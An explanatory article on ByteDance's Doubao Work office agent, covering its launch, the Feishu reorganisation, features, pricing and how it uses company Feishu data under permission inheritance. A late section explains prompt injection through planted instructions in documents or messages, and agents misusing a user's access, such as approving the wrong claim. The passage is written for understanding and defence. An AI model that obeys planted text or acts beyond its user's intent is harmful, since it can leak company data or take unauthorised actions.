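# Doubao Work, ByteDance's office agent, and its integration with Feishu

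## What Doubao Work is and how ByteDance came to launch it

Doubao Work (豆包工作) is an AI agent for office tasks. ByteDance, the Chinese technology company behind TikTok, released it on 25 August 2026 for individual users and for employees of companies that use Feishu, ByteDance's workplace platform. A user asks for a result, such as a report or a spreadsheet, and the software breaks the job into steps, calls the tools it needs and keeps working until it has produced it. It is available as a standalone desktop program, in the Doubao desktop app and in Feishu. ByteDance has since added a shared version for teams, called the AI coworker, and opened it to enterprise customers in early December, according to TechNode's *ByteDance opens Doubao Work’s AI coworkers to enterprise customers* (2026).

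### Doubao, Feishu and the office agent

Doubao is ByteDance's general-purpose AI assistant for consumers and the most widely used AI app in China. It had 382.3 million monthly users in June 2026, more than twice as many as Alibaba's Qwen, according to QuestMobile figures in Caixin's *ByteDance Consolidates AI Office Tools Around Doubao* (2026). Its daily active users (DAU) peaked at 145 million around the Lunar New Year in February, as Lv reported in *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* (2026).

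Feishu dates from 2016, and ByteDance released it to the public in 2019. Companies use it for chat, documents, meetings, calendars and approvals, so it comes to hold a fairly full record of what a company is doing, along with its organisation chart and file access rules. Its international counterpart is Lark, a name some English-language reports also use for Feishu.

An office agent works out the steps of a task itself, while an early chatbot did only the step it was given. DoNews' *份额第一却被字节下线*, a column on ByteDance's agent-building tool Coze, gives the example of an employee who sends colleagues a daily briefing on industry news. With an early chatbot, the employee found the articles, sifted them and pasted them into the chat window, and the chatbot wrote the summary. Coze let the employee automate the job by laying out the steps on a canvas and setting the rules for each one in advance,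 such as which sources to search, which hours to cover and what a summary must keep. With an agent, the employee asks for the briefing without laying out the steps, and the underlying model chooses which tool to call and what to look up next as it works.

That freedom can make mistakes harder to trace. If a briefing from a preset workflow misses an important story, its builder can check each step's output to find out whether the search, the filter or the summary lost it. With an agent that chooses its own steps, there may be no fixed series to inspect.

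A skill is a saved set of instructions for one kind of task, such as the team's rules for its briefing. An agent can load it, and colleagues can reuse it. A connector lets the agent read from or write to another program. Computer use means the agent operates software through the screen, clicking and typing as a person would, which helps where no connector exists.

The connection to Feishu gives Doubao Work knowledge of the company, which none of these tools can supply. An agent that can read the team's messages and meeting notes has some basis for judging which of the morning's stories matter to that team. In *字节加入企业办公Agent大战*, a launch-day report for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, 龙 described this link as the main difference between Doubao Work and other agents.

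### Aily and the "office tasks" mode

ByteDance had built most of this before August in two separate products, one of which was Feishu's own agent, Aily. Feishu first released Aily in September 2025 as a platform for organisations to develop agents. On 19 March 2026 it relaunched Aily as a personal agent that an employee could set up with a click, as Ren reported in *ByteDance's Feishu Updates OpenClaw-Style AI Agent* (2026). The new Aily handled daily reports, message tracking and data reporting, and built up a memory of its user's work and preferences. According to Feishu, Aily had the same permissions as its user, the company could trace everything it did, and sensitive operations required a person's confirmation. A Pro version released at the same time could break up complex tasks and run several at once.

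ByteDance was responding to OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger that had spread quickly among Chinese developers and businesses since the New Year. Many of them gave it instructions through a chat app, usually Feishu. CnTechPost's *ByteDance expands AI push with Feishu's answer to OpenClaw* quotes a count by the OpenClaw-China community that put Feishu's share of the connected messaging tools at 65.2%. A user community's count is rough, but it suggests that people were already using Feishu to direct an agent that ByteDance didn't own.

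Doubao was a consumer product before it moved into office work. In February ByteDance secured an exclusive partnership for Doubao with the Spring Festival Gala, China's New Year television show, while its rivals gave away cash and shopping. Lv argues that these campaigns bought short-lived traffic, and that such traffic is of little value to an AI company because every conversation uses computing power, so more users mean higher costs. The claim that the traffic was short-lived is weak for Doubao, given the size of its audience in June. But costs rise with use however loyal the users are, which gives a company good reason to look for paying customers.

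Doubao began charging on 24 June, when it introduced a professional edition with monthly plans from 68 to 500 yuan and a new mode for "office tasks" (办公任务模式). 杨 (2026) reported in the Science and Technology Daily article *豆包专业版上线* that the mode could take a work goal, divide it into tasks and carry them out with the user's own computer, a browser, documents and spreadsheets. It could also call skills and run jobs on a schedule. Subscribers got the mode with the Doubao 2.1 Pro model, while free users had a limited allowance with Doubao 2.1 Turbo. Doubao presented the change as a step from answering questions to serving as a productivity tool.

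Doubao Work grew out of this mode. Doubao already had planning, browser and computer control, skills and office software two months before the new brand existed. The June mode lacked the company's own information, which another team held.

### The July split of Feishu

On 30 July ByteDance split Feishu's staff in two. The product team merged with Doubao's under Zhao Qi, the head of Doubao. Xie Xin, who had led Feishu's development from the start, now reported to Zhao. The marketing, sales and customer service staff moved to Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud computing business, which sells companies access to its AI models. There they joined a new organisation called Creativity Service Platform, under Volcano Engine's head, Tan Dai. ByteDance told customers that Feishu's existing products and services would not change.

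李 (2026), in *字节跳动调整AI业务组织，对豆包、飞书与火山引擎进行重组整合*, a report for the newspaper National Business Daily, writes that some Feishu customers were already testing an enterprise edition of Doubao. Feishu's product team had helped develop it before ByteDance put the Doubao and Feishu teams under one manager. The enterprise edition worked directly with Feishu's documents, spreadsheets, meetings and group chats, and it could answer questions from a company's own knowledge base.

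*字节调整飞书、火山、豆包组织架构，ToB业务走向一体化*, an article from the technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体), called the merger the largest change to ByteDance's business with companies since 2021 and explained why it came after years apart. Before large language models, Feishu and Volcano Engine shared many customers and could pass each other sales leads, but their products worked independently. Alibaba tried to join its workplace app DingTalk to its cloud business in 2020, and some in the industry later judged the attempt premature for that reason. To finish a real piece of work, an agent needs a model and computing power, which Volcano Engine had, and the company's data, permissions and tools, which Feishu had.

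This is a good explanation for the closer ties between the three businesses but a weaker one for cutting Feishu in half, since a company can connect two products without dissolving the sales force of one. TMTPost points to a precedent for the split. Volcano Engine already sold the enterprise versions of Coze and of Trae, ByteDance's AI coding product, while other teams developed them, and Feishu now followed the same pattern.

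李 put the annual recurring revenue (ARR) of ByteDance's AI model business at 4 billion US dollars. ARR usually means the yearly value of current subscriptions, but this figure scales up customers' average consumption in July to a full year, so it would change with their usage. It covers the whole model business and predates Doubao Work.

ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, explained the thinking at a company-wide meeting in August. He said that AI was advancing in productivity faster than the company had expected, and that this had made business customers more important. 财经杂志's *字节跳动发布“豆包工作”，大厂AI办公竞争加剧* (2026), an article from the business magazine Caijing, reports that Liang also hoped Doubao would become a "trunk" business that would draw ByteDance's existing products together.

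### Trae, Coze and the release on 25 August

ByteDance had four products to bring together, all aimed at much the same users: Trae Work, Coze, Aily and Doubao's own office mode. Trae started in 2025 as a code editor for programmers, competing with the American product Cursor, and then expanded into Trae Work, a tool for office staff of every kind. Coze began in 2023 as a way to build chatbots without writing code, and its version 3.0, released in 2026, was a platform on which teams worked with AI.

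On 24 August, 36Kr and other news outlets reported that the entire Trae and Coze teams would move into Doubao and answer to Zhao Qi. ByteDance would combine Trae Work and Coze with Doubao's work functions. Trae's code editor and command-line tool would continue as a line of programming products under the Doubao brand.

ByteDance did not dispute the reports. *豆包工作”上场* (2026), in 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today), printed its reply, which Caixin also received. ByteDance said the change would coordinate product and technical resources better and improve users' experience of AI at work, and it promised that existing users would keep their rights and benefits. That reason could apply to almost any merger, but Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, gave 北京商报 a more specific one. He said that competitors were pushing ByteDance to move faster, and that a single team would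 need fewer people's agreement to act.

ByteDance released Doubao Work the next morning. ByteDance and Feishu posted the same message on their official accounts on the messaging app WeChat, introducing "a new partner". Anyone could download the desktop program or update the Doubao desktop app, and new users received 30 days of subscription benefits free. In Feishu, the button that had opened Doubao's enterprise edition now opened Doubao Work, so for companies that had taken part in the July test, the launch was partly a change of name.

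### What became of Trae and Coze

Trae continues as a product. In the autumn ByteDance merged its office and coding versions, Trae Work and Trae Code, into a single Trae, according to *Trae*, DoNews' running list of headlines on the product. The list also includes reports that Trae's former head, Shi Yang, had left to found an office AI company. Trae's users then moved to a joint Doubao and Feishu account from 18 November. They kept their code, project history and paid memberships, if DoNews' *TRAE账号将于11月18日自动升级为豆包飞书账号* (2026) is right; the site labels it as machine-generated.

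ByteDance is ending some of Coze's paid plans, chiefly those for companies. It stopped selling the enterprise plans to new customers on 30 November. Older plans bought through Volcano Engine end on 31 December 2026, with refunds for unused time, and the current enterprise plans end a year later. In early November, 东方财富网's *字节AI应用“扣子”将全面下线 团队此前已并入豆包* (2026) announced in its headline that all of Coze would shut down, but the notice behind the story covered only these paid plans.

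Individual users keep Coze under a new name, TRAE Lite (TRAE 轻量版). Coze announced on 4 December that the change would happen on 11 December. IT之家's *字节“扣子”品牌12月11日起将升级为TRAE轻量版* (2026) reports that functions, paid benefits and stored work carry over, and that users who link their accounts can spend the same credits in both Trae and TRAE Lite. Coze's old web addresses stop working after 7 January 2027, but services that users have already deployed keep their addresses.

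ByteDance has essentially kept its August promise to these users. Companies on Coze's enterprise plans have less reason to be satisfied. They can use what they paid for until their contracts or the plans run out, but ByteDance was still working on the replacement plans when it gave notice. 每日经济新闻's *字节旗下扣子：推进企业级服务产品整合升级，现售企业版将先暂停新售* (2026) reports that ByteDance would explain how to export files and workflows in a later announcement. As recently as July, it had raised the monthly price of the standard enterprise plan from 498 to 980 yuan and increased the number of seats from two to five. The August reports suggested that Coze would be combined with Doubao's tools for work, but ByteDance placed it under Trae in December.

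## What ByteDance says the agent can do

Without the Feishu connection, Doubao Work is an office agent for one person. It works from the user's instructions, the files on their computer and what it finds on the web. Most of what is publicly known about its functions comes from ByteDance's announcements, which Chinese news outlets repeated with little change. The announcements list what the agent can do but give almost no figures on how well it performs.

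### One task from start to finish

A marketing manager can ask in one request for a report on the electric scooter market, a spreadsheet of sales figures and slides for a meeting. The agent splits the request into smaller jobs, such as finding the figures, arranging them in a table, looking for trends, writing the text and laying out the slides. It then picks a tool for each job. It can gather and compare information in a browser, and it has built-in office software for analysing the numbers and producing the document, spreadsheet and slide deck.

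The agent can also make and edit images, videos, web pages and apps, according to 财经网's launch-day report, *字节跳动发布豆包工作，与飞书深度打通* (2026). The manager could therefore ask for an interactive sales dashboard instead of slides. Doubao's "office tasks" mode already built such apps in June. According to the company's description, reported by 龙 in *豆包正式推出收费版，三档定价、最高一年6000元，贵不贵？*, the apps can include a database and controls over who can use them, and users can share them with colleagues or outside partners through a link. Doubao's examples were project boards, event registration systems and tools for collecting customer feedback.

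If the manager wants to change one paragraph of the report, they can draw a box around it and say what should change, and the agent rewrites that part without generating the whole file again. The same works for part of a spreadsheet, a slide or a web page. This matters most late in a job, when the user has already checked the rest of the file and doesn't want to check it again. But if the manager corrects a sales figure on a slide, the same figure may still be wrong in the spreadsheet and the report, and ByteDance has not promised that the agent will find it there.

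DoNews reported that ByteDance added several tools for steering a long task on 14 October. A user can select passages in the agent's replies, comment on each and send all the comments together. A sidebar shows the jobs in progress, the files produced so far, and the skills and connectors in use. The user can also start a new conversation from any message, which carries over the earlier context and leaves the original conversation unchanged. The manager could use this to try a second structure for the report, or to run the same request on a different model.

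### Acting on a computer

The agent can operate the browser and other programs on the user's computer once the user authorises it. ByteDance's examples include processing data in specialist software, filling in forms and comparing material from several places. In June the office mode could also sort local files and move information between applications once the user had explicitly authorised it.

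It is less clear whether a single authorisation covers a whole task or only one sensitive step. The difference matters, as 龙's demonstration of the June mode shows. 龙 had Doubao organise material in a folder, find the text for a particular date in a document and schedule a post from an official account on Weibo, a Chinese social network. A mistake in the folder is easy to fix, but the post is published under an organisation's name, so a user has good reason to want to see it first.

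Connectors need their own authorisation. Doubao Work has a built-in list of connectors, and users can add others. One that is not on the list is Caoliao, a Chinese QR code service. Its help page says the user opens a new conversation and sends the agent a block of text that looks like code, and the agent installs the connector. Caoliao must first approve the account. The connector's authorisation covers the whole organisation's data, so Caoliao recommends that the organisation's chief administrator grant it. Otherwise, an employee who only wants help with a few QR codes could give the agent far more access than the job needs.

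### Cloud computers, phones and squads

For long tasks, the agent can use a cloud computer, a machine in a data centre that the user reaches over the internet. The task continues there after the user has switched off their own computer. This arrangement suits the scooter report if its sources are on the web. Once the manager's laptop is off, the cloud computer can use files stored only on that laptop if someone has already uploaded them, but not otherwise.

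A user who is away from the office can control their own computer from a phone and carry on with unfinished work. The computer has to stay on and connected because the work still happens there, but the user keeps access to its files and installed programs.

The user can also assemble several specialised agents into a squad that divides up a task. 财经网 gives the example of combining data, research and design agents to produce a data research report. For the scooter report, one agent might build the spreadsheet while another collected sources and a third designed the slides. A squad works for the person who assembled it, unlike the AI coworker, which a whole team shares.

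Dividing the work among agents is appealing when the parts need different instructions and tools, but an error can pass from one agent to the next. For example, if the research agent misreads a figure, the design agent may turn the error into a convincing chart. ByteDance has not published a comparison of squads with a single agent, so there is no evidence yet on whether the benefit outweighs this risk.

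### Workbenches and imported history

In early November ByteDance added workbenches (工作台) for 21 professional settings, including finance, medicine and education. Users can also build their own workspace. 凤凰网科技's *豆包工作上线三个月战报* (2026) presents the workbenches as a way to make the product easier to start using, which is plausible for people who don't know which skills and tools to choose. The "medicine" label shows whom the workbench is for, but it isn't evidence that the answers are medically reliable.

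Doubao Work can import a user's standing instructions, skills, connectors, working memory, projects and past conversations from other AI products. 第一财经's *豆包工作上线新功能，支持跨AI产品一键导入已有配置* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and ByteDance's own Trae Work among the supported products. The user opens the settings, chooses "data import and sync" (数据导入与同步) and selects what to move. Imported conversations keep their context, so the user can continue them in Doubao Work. ByteDance announced the import feature with the October tools, though 凤凰网科技 dates it to November.

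The import reaches only content stored on the user's computer, not content in another company's cloud. It works well for Claude Code, which keeps its session records locally. ChatGPT normally keeps conversations on OpenAI's servers, so its users may find much less to import than the phrase "one-click import" suggests. ByteDance says the available sources and content depend on what the desktop program shows.

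Doubao Work also automatically syncs imported data to the cloud, according to DoNews. A programmer's old sessions may contain an employer's code or a client's details, so anyone importing them should check that they are allowed to upload that material.

### The choice of models

Doubao Work first ran only on ByteDance's own models. ByteDance added models from other companies for team and enterprise subscribers on 29 October, and for everyone on 12 November. Users can now choose between ByteDance's Doubao 2.1 Lite and Doubao 2.1 Pro and several outside models. 李 (2026), in *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元*, names three of the outside models, all from Chinese companies: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Zhipu's GLM 5.3, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

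The model does the planning and writing, while Doubao Work supplies the tools around it. In *豆包工作开放第三方模型，三个任务实测性价比惊人*, a DoNews column, 鸿辰 (2026) compares the model to a car's engine, and the software that manages context, runs tools and tracks costs to the chassis and gearbox. 鸿辰 argues that no single model stays ahead for long, so a product should let users match the model to the task. The argument is sound, but choosing a model adds work for the user. The marketing manager has to judge whether a scooter report needs an expensive model or a cheap one, and most office workers have little basis for deciding.

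ByteDance gives each model in the menu a quota multiplier (额度消耗倍率), which shows how quickly the model uses up the user's allowance. 爱范儿's *刚刚，豆包工作官宣接入 Kimi、DeepSeek，AI 模型自由来了* (2026) explains that a lower multiplier usually means a cheaper model. As a hypothetical example, if a task uses 20 points at a multiplier of 1, the same amount of work would use 10 points at 0.5 and 60 points at 3.

ByteDance reduced the multipliers for Doubao 2.1 Lite and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at the same time. It also introduced a temporary discount for certain models during set hours on working days and holidays. A user with a long, non-urgent job could use less of the allowance by waiting for those hours.

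The multiplier makes models easier to compare but does not give the price of a finished task, which also depends on how much work the model does before the user accepts the result. Users can see the multiplier in advance, but not the amount of work. A cheap model may take more steps than an expensive one, or produce a draft that the user has to send back twice.

鸿辰 gives one of the few concrete examples of how many points a job uses. Using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 鸿辰 asked for an animated web page of a rocket launching and returning to its tower. The job took about 50 minutes and used 19.6 points, about a tenth of the 200 free points users received on a normal day at the time. Users received double on Mondays and could earn more by completing tasks.

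鸿辰's other jobs cost nothing, because Doubao Work was not charging for "simple, small" tasks. They included an analysis of a 110-page half-year report by the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai and a study of a liquor market with 19 listed companies. Few people would call either task small, which suggests that users can't easily predict which tasks will be free. The column reads like an advertisement and ends with a call for readers to take advantage of the offer. Its figures are a useful record of a mid-November promotion but a poor guide to what regular use will cost later.

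### What individual users pay

The June prices of Doubao's professional edition are the only monthly prices ByteDance has announced for individuals. 每日经济新闻's *豆包专业版采用三级阶梯定价方案，最高一年6000元* (2026) gives the prices and allowances from Doubao's official account. The last column below shows each price divided by its allowance.

| Plan | Monthly price | Allowance | Price per standard allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
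| Standard | 68 yuan | at least 5 times the free allowance | 68 yuan |
| Enhanced | 200 yuan | 4 times standard | 50 yuan |
| Premium | 500 yuan | 10 times standard | 50 yuan |

The enhanced plan costs about a quarter less per unit of use than the standard plan. The premium plan offers no further discount, so it makes sense only for someone who would use up the enhanced plan's allowance. ByteDance also announced a price of 38 yuan for university students on the standard plan and said Doubao's existing free functions would stay free.

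It is uncertain whether these prices still apply to Doubao Work. At launch, users got 30 free days of "subscription access", according to TechNode. eWeek's *ByteDance Doubao Work* (2026) noted on launch day that ByteDance had not announced what users would pay afterwards. TechNode's wording suggests an existing subscription, most likely the June plans, because they covered the mode that became Doubao Work, but this is an inference. November's points and multipliers have since changed how much use an allowance covers.

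In June, the standard plan cost about half as much as ChatGPT Plus, which 龙 put at 135 yuan a month. The premium plan cost about three quarters as much as the cheaper version of ChatGPT Pro, which was 677 yuan. Moonshot's plans for Kimi ran from 49 to 699 yuan, so Doubao was not especially cheap by Chinese standards. Each company measures its allowance differently, and a plan with a lower monthly price may cover less work.

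ByteDance had a strong reason to limit use. 龙 cites a report by the Chinese technology outlet LatePost that Doubao used tens of millions of yuan of computing power a day and earned less than one million. The brokerage Guolian Minsheng Securities estimated that a day's free service cost 132 to 240 million yuan. By either estimate, Doubao's costs were many times its income before it started charging. An agent that works for 50 minutes on one request can use far more computing power than a chatbot answering a question, so unlimited use at 68 yuan a month would be hard to sustain.

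### What companies pay

Companies have separate team and enterprise subscriptions. TMTPost reported on 29 October that the outside models were on by default for these customers. A company doesn't need a contract with Moonshot or DeepSeek, because ByteDance deducts the usage from the company's existing balance of "AI points". This is convenient for employees, but an administrator who wants to control spending or decide which companies' models handle the firm's work has to check the settings once the models are already on.

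The prices of points and subscriptions are not public. In September, 华尔街见闻's *飞书aily与豆包工作融合后将大幅降价* relayed a report by the news site Jiemian about plans for the business product after its merger with Aily. Several unnamed sources told Jiemian that ByteDance would charge entirely by tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and that the price would fall sharply. ByteDance was also developing smaller models to reduce customers' costs. Feishu had not responded when Jiemian published the story.

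The October release partly matches that account, since companies pay for outside models by usage, but it does not confirm the large price cut. The sources had also expected companies to be able to plug in models they had bought themselves and pay the model makers directly. Under the October arrangement, ByteDance is the seller instead. For a company with a discount from a model maker, that difference could matter more than the choice of models.

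### Stated functions and measured performance

ByteDance has described the agent's results as high in quality since the launch. In June it said the underlying Doubao 2.1 models could reliably complete programming tasks at the standard companies require, according to 新京报's *豆包专业版上线* (2026). ByteDance gave no success rate with either statement or in its later announcements about Doubao Work. The announcements establish that the agent has a function, such as filling in forms, but not how often it succeeds.

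The closest thing to a measurement is TMTPost's launch report that Doubao Work had passed two certifications, one for the abilities of office agents and one based on a cloud benchmark. The report gave no scores and did not name the certifying body. A pass means that the product met a minimum standard, but without knowing the tasks and the pass mark, a buyer can't use it to compare Doubao Work with another agent or estimate how much checking its work will need.

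The missing figure matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because a long task has many steps at which the agent can fail. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent and go uncorrected, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will do so about 82% of the time. Agents can notice and fix some of their errors, so these numbers don't predict how well Doubao Work will perform. But a difference in reliability too small to notice in a short demonstration can determine whether someone can leave a cloud computer running overnight and trust the result.

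Since November, the same request may run on any of at least five models, with one agent or a squad, so a single success rate would no longer be enough. A result from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is little guide to how Doubao 2.1 Pro performs. To be useful, a published figure would have to show how often users accepted the work without correcting it, and for which model and kind of task.

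## How the agent uses a company's Feishu data

Employees log in to Doubao Work with the Feishu account they already use for chat and meetings. The agent can then search and read company information on their behalf, so they don't have to upload files first or explain the background to each task.

### Logging in with a Feishu account

An employee can log in through the desktop program or open the agent inside Feishu. After an update, Doubao Work appears at the bottom of the Feishu window, according to 北京商报. It replaced Doubao's enterprise edition there.

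ByteDance said in its launch statement, carried by 财经网, that the agent could draw on chat records, documents, meeting notes and calendars. Jiemian adds knowledge bases and business processes. This material is the company's enterprise context, which an agent uses to work out how the work stands. The organisation chart and staff directory also matter, because an agent that finds an overdue task has to know whom to ask about it.

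The agent can read an item only if the user has permission to open it in Feishu and has authorised the agent to use it. Feishu's command-line tool, which lets people and agents operate Feishu by typed commands, shows how this authorisation can work. According to the tool's documentation (Lark, 2026), a user can, for example, authorise access to only the calendar and tasks. The agent then can't read the user's messages, even though the user can.

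The same documentation gives the fullest public list of what an agent can do in Feishu. An agent can search messages, read and edit documents, look up colleagues, create calendar events, send email, and approve or reject requests. ByteDance built the tool for agents in general, so Doubao Work's functions may differ.

### From a question to a shared report

*深度体验豆包工作48小时，我发现通用Agent搞不定的企业场景，它有了新解法* (2026), an account of a two-day trial by the technology outlet 智东西, describes how the agent handled one request. The outlet was covering the electronics fair IFA, and its reporter asked the agent how the project in the group chat was progressing, without saying which files to read.

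The agent first used a company search engine that looks for meaning as well as matching words. It classified the request as a review that needed several sources, but the search found no direct match. It then switched to Feishu's messaging tools, found the group by approximately matching its name, and fetched the messages. These included links to a project plan and to an article schedule in Feishu Base, Feishu's combination of a spreadsheet and a database.

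Next, the agent read the plan. To read the schedule, it identified the Base from its link, listed the tables and fetched all the records, which showed the progress and status of each article.

The reporter then asked for a weekly report. The agent reused the data it had collected and wrote an overview, a list of articles with their progress, a breakdown of each person's workload, and a section on risks with suggestions. It saved the report as a Feishu document and returned a shareable link. One article showed no progress, so the reporter asked the agent to send a reminder. The agent tagged the person responsible in a message with the article's details and deadline.

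The agent could also use last week's planning meeting for the same report. According to Lark's documentation, an agent can search meeting records and retrieve a summary, a to-do list and a transcript. Suppose the team agreed in the meeting to move a deadline from Tuesday to Thursday, but nobody changed the schedule in Base. If the agent checks both sources and finds that the meeting took place after the last change to the schedule, it can report Thursday and point out the conflict. An agent that reads only the schedule will report Tuesday and may send someone an unnecessary reminder.

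The zero in 智东西's schedule raises a similar problem, because the reporter at the fair may not have started the article or may have written half of it without updating the table. Feishu gives the agent what people recorded, which can differ from what they have done. A team that keeps its schedule up to date will therefore get better reports than one that settles most things in conversation.

The tools in this example are packaged as skills, with separate ones for company search, reading and writing documents, querying Base, and handling messages. Companies can also add their own skills. 智东西 saved its schedule summary as a skill for the rest of the team.

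Saving the report in Feishu lets colleagues correct it where they already work. According to 爱范儿, Feishu 8.0, which ByteDance presented on 15 September, would let users call an agent from a comment on a document and have it change the text. It would also let them preview and edit agent-made web pages and formatted text files without leaving Feishu.

A saved report also becomes part of the record the agent searches, so next week's report can build on this week's. But if this week's report contains a wrong deadline, the agent may find it again and treat it as fact, so it is worth correcting the saved document as well as telling colleagues.

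### Two employees ask the same question

With permission inheritance, an agent acting for a user can access only what that user is allowed to access. Suppose Chen, a marketing manager, and Lin, a designer, both ask Doubao Work for the autumn campaign budget. Chen can open the budget spreadsheet, which shows 2 million yuan after a recent cut. Lin can't open the spreadsheet but can open a campaign plan from the summer, which lists the budget as 3 million yuan, so the agent could give Lin the outdated figure.

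Chen's agent should answer 2 million and Lin's may answer 3 million. The rule has worked, because Lin's agent has not revealed anything from the spreadsheet. But Lin now has an outdated figure, and nothing Lin can read shows that it is wrong. Warning Lin that a newer file exists would disclose something about a file Lin has no right to see. It would be safer for the agent to give the date and source of its figure, so that Lin knows to check with Chen.

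If a company copied all its documents into one collection and let every employee search it, Lin could look up colleagues' salaries or the terms of a confidential deal. Permission inheritance prevents this by applying the company's existing Feishu access rules to the agent. The company doesn't have to write a second set, and if Chen moves to another department and loses access to the spreadsheet, Chen's agent should lose it too.

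The AI coworker has its own identity and permissions and doesn't depend on any one employee's account (爱范儿, *入职要老板审批，上班是个e 人，豆包工作 AI 同事让我们离不开了*, 2026).

### What permission inheritance does not prevent

The rule copies existing permissions, including any that are too broad. For example, a salary spreadsheet that anyone in the company can open may have gone unnoticed for years because few people knew where it was. An agent that searches by meaning could find it in seconds. Companies therefore have a reason to review their old sharing settings before connecting an agent to Feishu.

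Information can also leave a restricted file through a document the agent writes. If Chen asks for a campaign summary and shares it with the whole department, Lin can read the budget there without opening the spreadsheet. The agent was allowed to read the figure for Chen, who was allowed to share the summary. People make this mistake without AI too, but an agent can combine dozens of sources in one report, and Chen may not notice that one of them was confidential.

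An agent can misuse access that its user legitimately has. If a user can approve expense claims, an agent with that user's authorisation may be able to approve them too. If the agent misunderstands an instruction and approves the wrong claim, a permission check won't stop it, because the user is allowed to approve that claim.

Another risk is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a document, message or web page. The agent is supposed to treat the text as material to read, but it may follow the instructions as if the user had written them. The agent inherits the user's permissions, so the damage is limited to what the user could do. If the user is a senior manager, that is still a great deal, and it may be far more than the author of the planted text could do alone.

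Lark's documentation warns that an agent using the command-line tool acts under the user's identity, and that prompt injection, invented output and unpredictable behaviour could lead to leaks of sensitive data or unauthorised operations. The tool's default protections reduce these risks but don't remove them. The documentation recommends keeping a bot that uses the tool as a private assistant and out of group chats, where other people could exploit its owner's permissions. The warning is about the command-line tool, but the reasoning applies to any agent that reads other people's text and acts with its user's access, including Doubao Work.

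Asking the user to confirm important actions helps guard against both misunderstandings and planted instructions. Feishu's command-line tool, for example, can show what a command would do before running it. The check works only if users read what they are confirming, and someone who confirms fifty harmless actions a day may well miss a harmful one.

On Windows, Doubao Work also runs tasks in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. According to a DoNews column by 郑施婧, the user can watch the agent work, pause it, take over or undo its steps. This protects the user's own files and programs well, but it offers less protection in Feishu, where a colleague may read a message from the agent before the user can undo it.

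Connectors to other companies' software can bypass permission inheritance. The Caoliao connector, for instance, gives the agent access to the whole organisation's data even when the user can see only some of its projects. An employee who can't open a payroll form in Caoliao could therefore read it through Doubao Work. The connector is still in beta and can only read data, so the agent can't alter the form. A company has to check each connector separately, because Feishu's rules don't control which data another service provides.

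### What Feishu 8.0 opened to agents

ByteDance presented Feishu 8.0 at a conference in Beijing on 15 September, where it publicly showed Feishu and Doubao Work as a combined offering for the first time since the July reorganisation. Xie Xin, who leads Feishu, said it would from then on serve agents as well as people.

Agents can connect to Feishu through its APIs, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) or its command-line tool. APIs let one program request data or actions from another. MCP is a common standard for connecting tools to AI models, so developers don't have to build a separate link for each model. The command-line tool suits agents that already work by typing commands, as many coding agents do.

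Agents could already do much of this before Feishu 8.0, which expanded their access. Lark published the command-line tool's first full release on 28 March, with 19 skills covering 11 areas of work. By early August the tool had 26 skills covering 18 areas and could call more than 2,500 of Feishu's APIs.

According to 华商韬略's *上班了！认识下新同事* (2026), ByteDance said at the conference that since March, the number of Feishu functions open to agents had risen from 247 to 767, the success rate had risen from 78% to 95%, and execution had become 39% faster.

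The success rate probably describes single operations, such as fetching the records of a table, though the article doesn't define it. If so, longer jobs benefit more. 智东西's project report took about eight operations. Assuming independent failures and no retries, the chance of all eight succeeding would rise from about 14% to 66%. An operation can also succeed but be the wrong one, for example if the agent fetches messages from a group with a similar name.

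Companies can manage agents with Feishu's existing permission settings, app controls and audit records. According to Jiemian, managers can see which permissions an agent has, how much people use it, what it costs and what it has done. Audit records are mainly useful after something goes wrong. If a false expense claim were approved under Chen's name, the company would need to know whether Chen or the agent approved it. 智东西 reports that every call and change the agent makes is recorded, so the company should be able to find out if the records also separate the agent's actions from the user's.

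Companies can also run their own agents in Feishu and connect agents from other suppliers alongside Doubao Work, according to Jiemian. Lark publishes the command-line tool as open source and says it works with popular AI tools. A company that prefers another agent can therefore give it access to much of the same information. Doubao Work is easier to set up because an employee only has to log in, while connecting an outside agent through the command-line tool requires installing the tool, setting up an app and authorising access.

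### Data separation, certifications and privacy

ByteDance says Doubao Work keeps personal and company data separate, according to TMTPost's launch report. This matters because the same person may use Doubao at home and Doubao Work in the office. In that statement, ByteDance doesn't explain how the separation works. It could mean separate storage, separate accounts or a rule about which conversations the agent can search. A company would also want to know what happens to a work file that an employee opens while logged in with a personal account.

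智东西 also reports that a company can restrict which devices run the agent and how much each person uses it, and that ByteDance encrypts data in storage and in transit. These are sensible measures against data theft and runaway costs. But encryption does little to stop the agent from misusing its access, because the agent has to read decrypted data to do its job.

智东西 attributes the two certifications from the launch to Doubao Work's security design, and calls the product one of the first office agents in China to pass both. But the certifications' names suggest that they test performance rather than security. 智东西 doesn't say who issued them or describe the tests, so a buyer has no reason to think, based on the certifications, that anyone outside ByteDance has examined how the product protects data.

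Searches found no privacy terms specific to Doubao Work and no independent criticism of its data security. Such terms would normally cover how long ByteDance keeps a company's data, who can see it and whether ByteDance trains models on it. The lack of criticism is only weak evidence that the product is secure, because it is little more than three months old, outside researchers can't easily inspect how an agent behaves inside a customer's Feishu, and companies may have kept incidents to themselves. Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist at the enterprise AI company AInnovation, told Yicai in a general remark about the market that AI for companies places high demands on a supplier's information security.

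It is also unclear who processes company data when an employee chooses an outside model, such as Kimi or DeepSeek. To summarise a group chat, the model has to process the messages. ByteDance might run a copy of the model on its own servers, so the messages could stay with ByteDance. Or it might send them to the model's maker, which would handle them under its own terms. Permission inheritance only controls which messages the agent may read for a user, so it doesn't determine whose servers process them. The outside models are on by default for companies, so an administrator who needs to keep company data with a single supplier should find out from ByteDance where the data is processed or switch these models off.

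## The shared agent that joins a team as an AI coworker

A user's own Doubao Work agent uses that user's access to Feishu. The AI coworker (AI同事) has its own Feishu identity and permissions, and several people can give it work. If Chen, the marketing manager, goes on leave, nobody gives Chen's agent any tasks, but the AI coworker can keep working on the campaign for Lin and the rest of the team.

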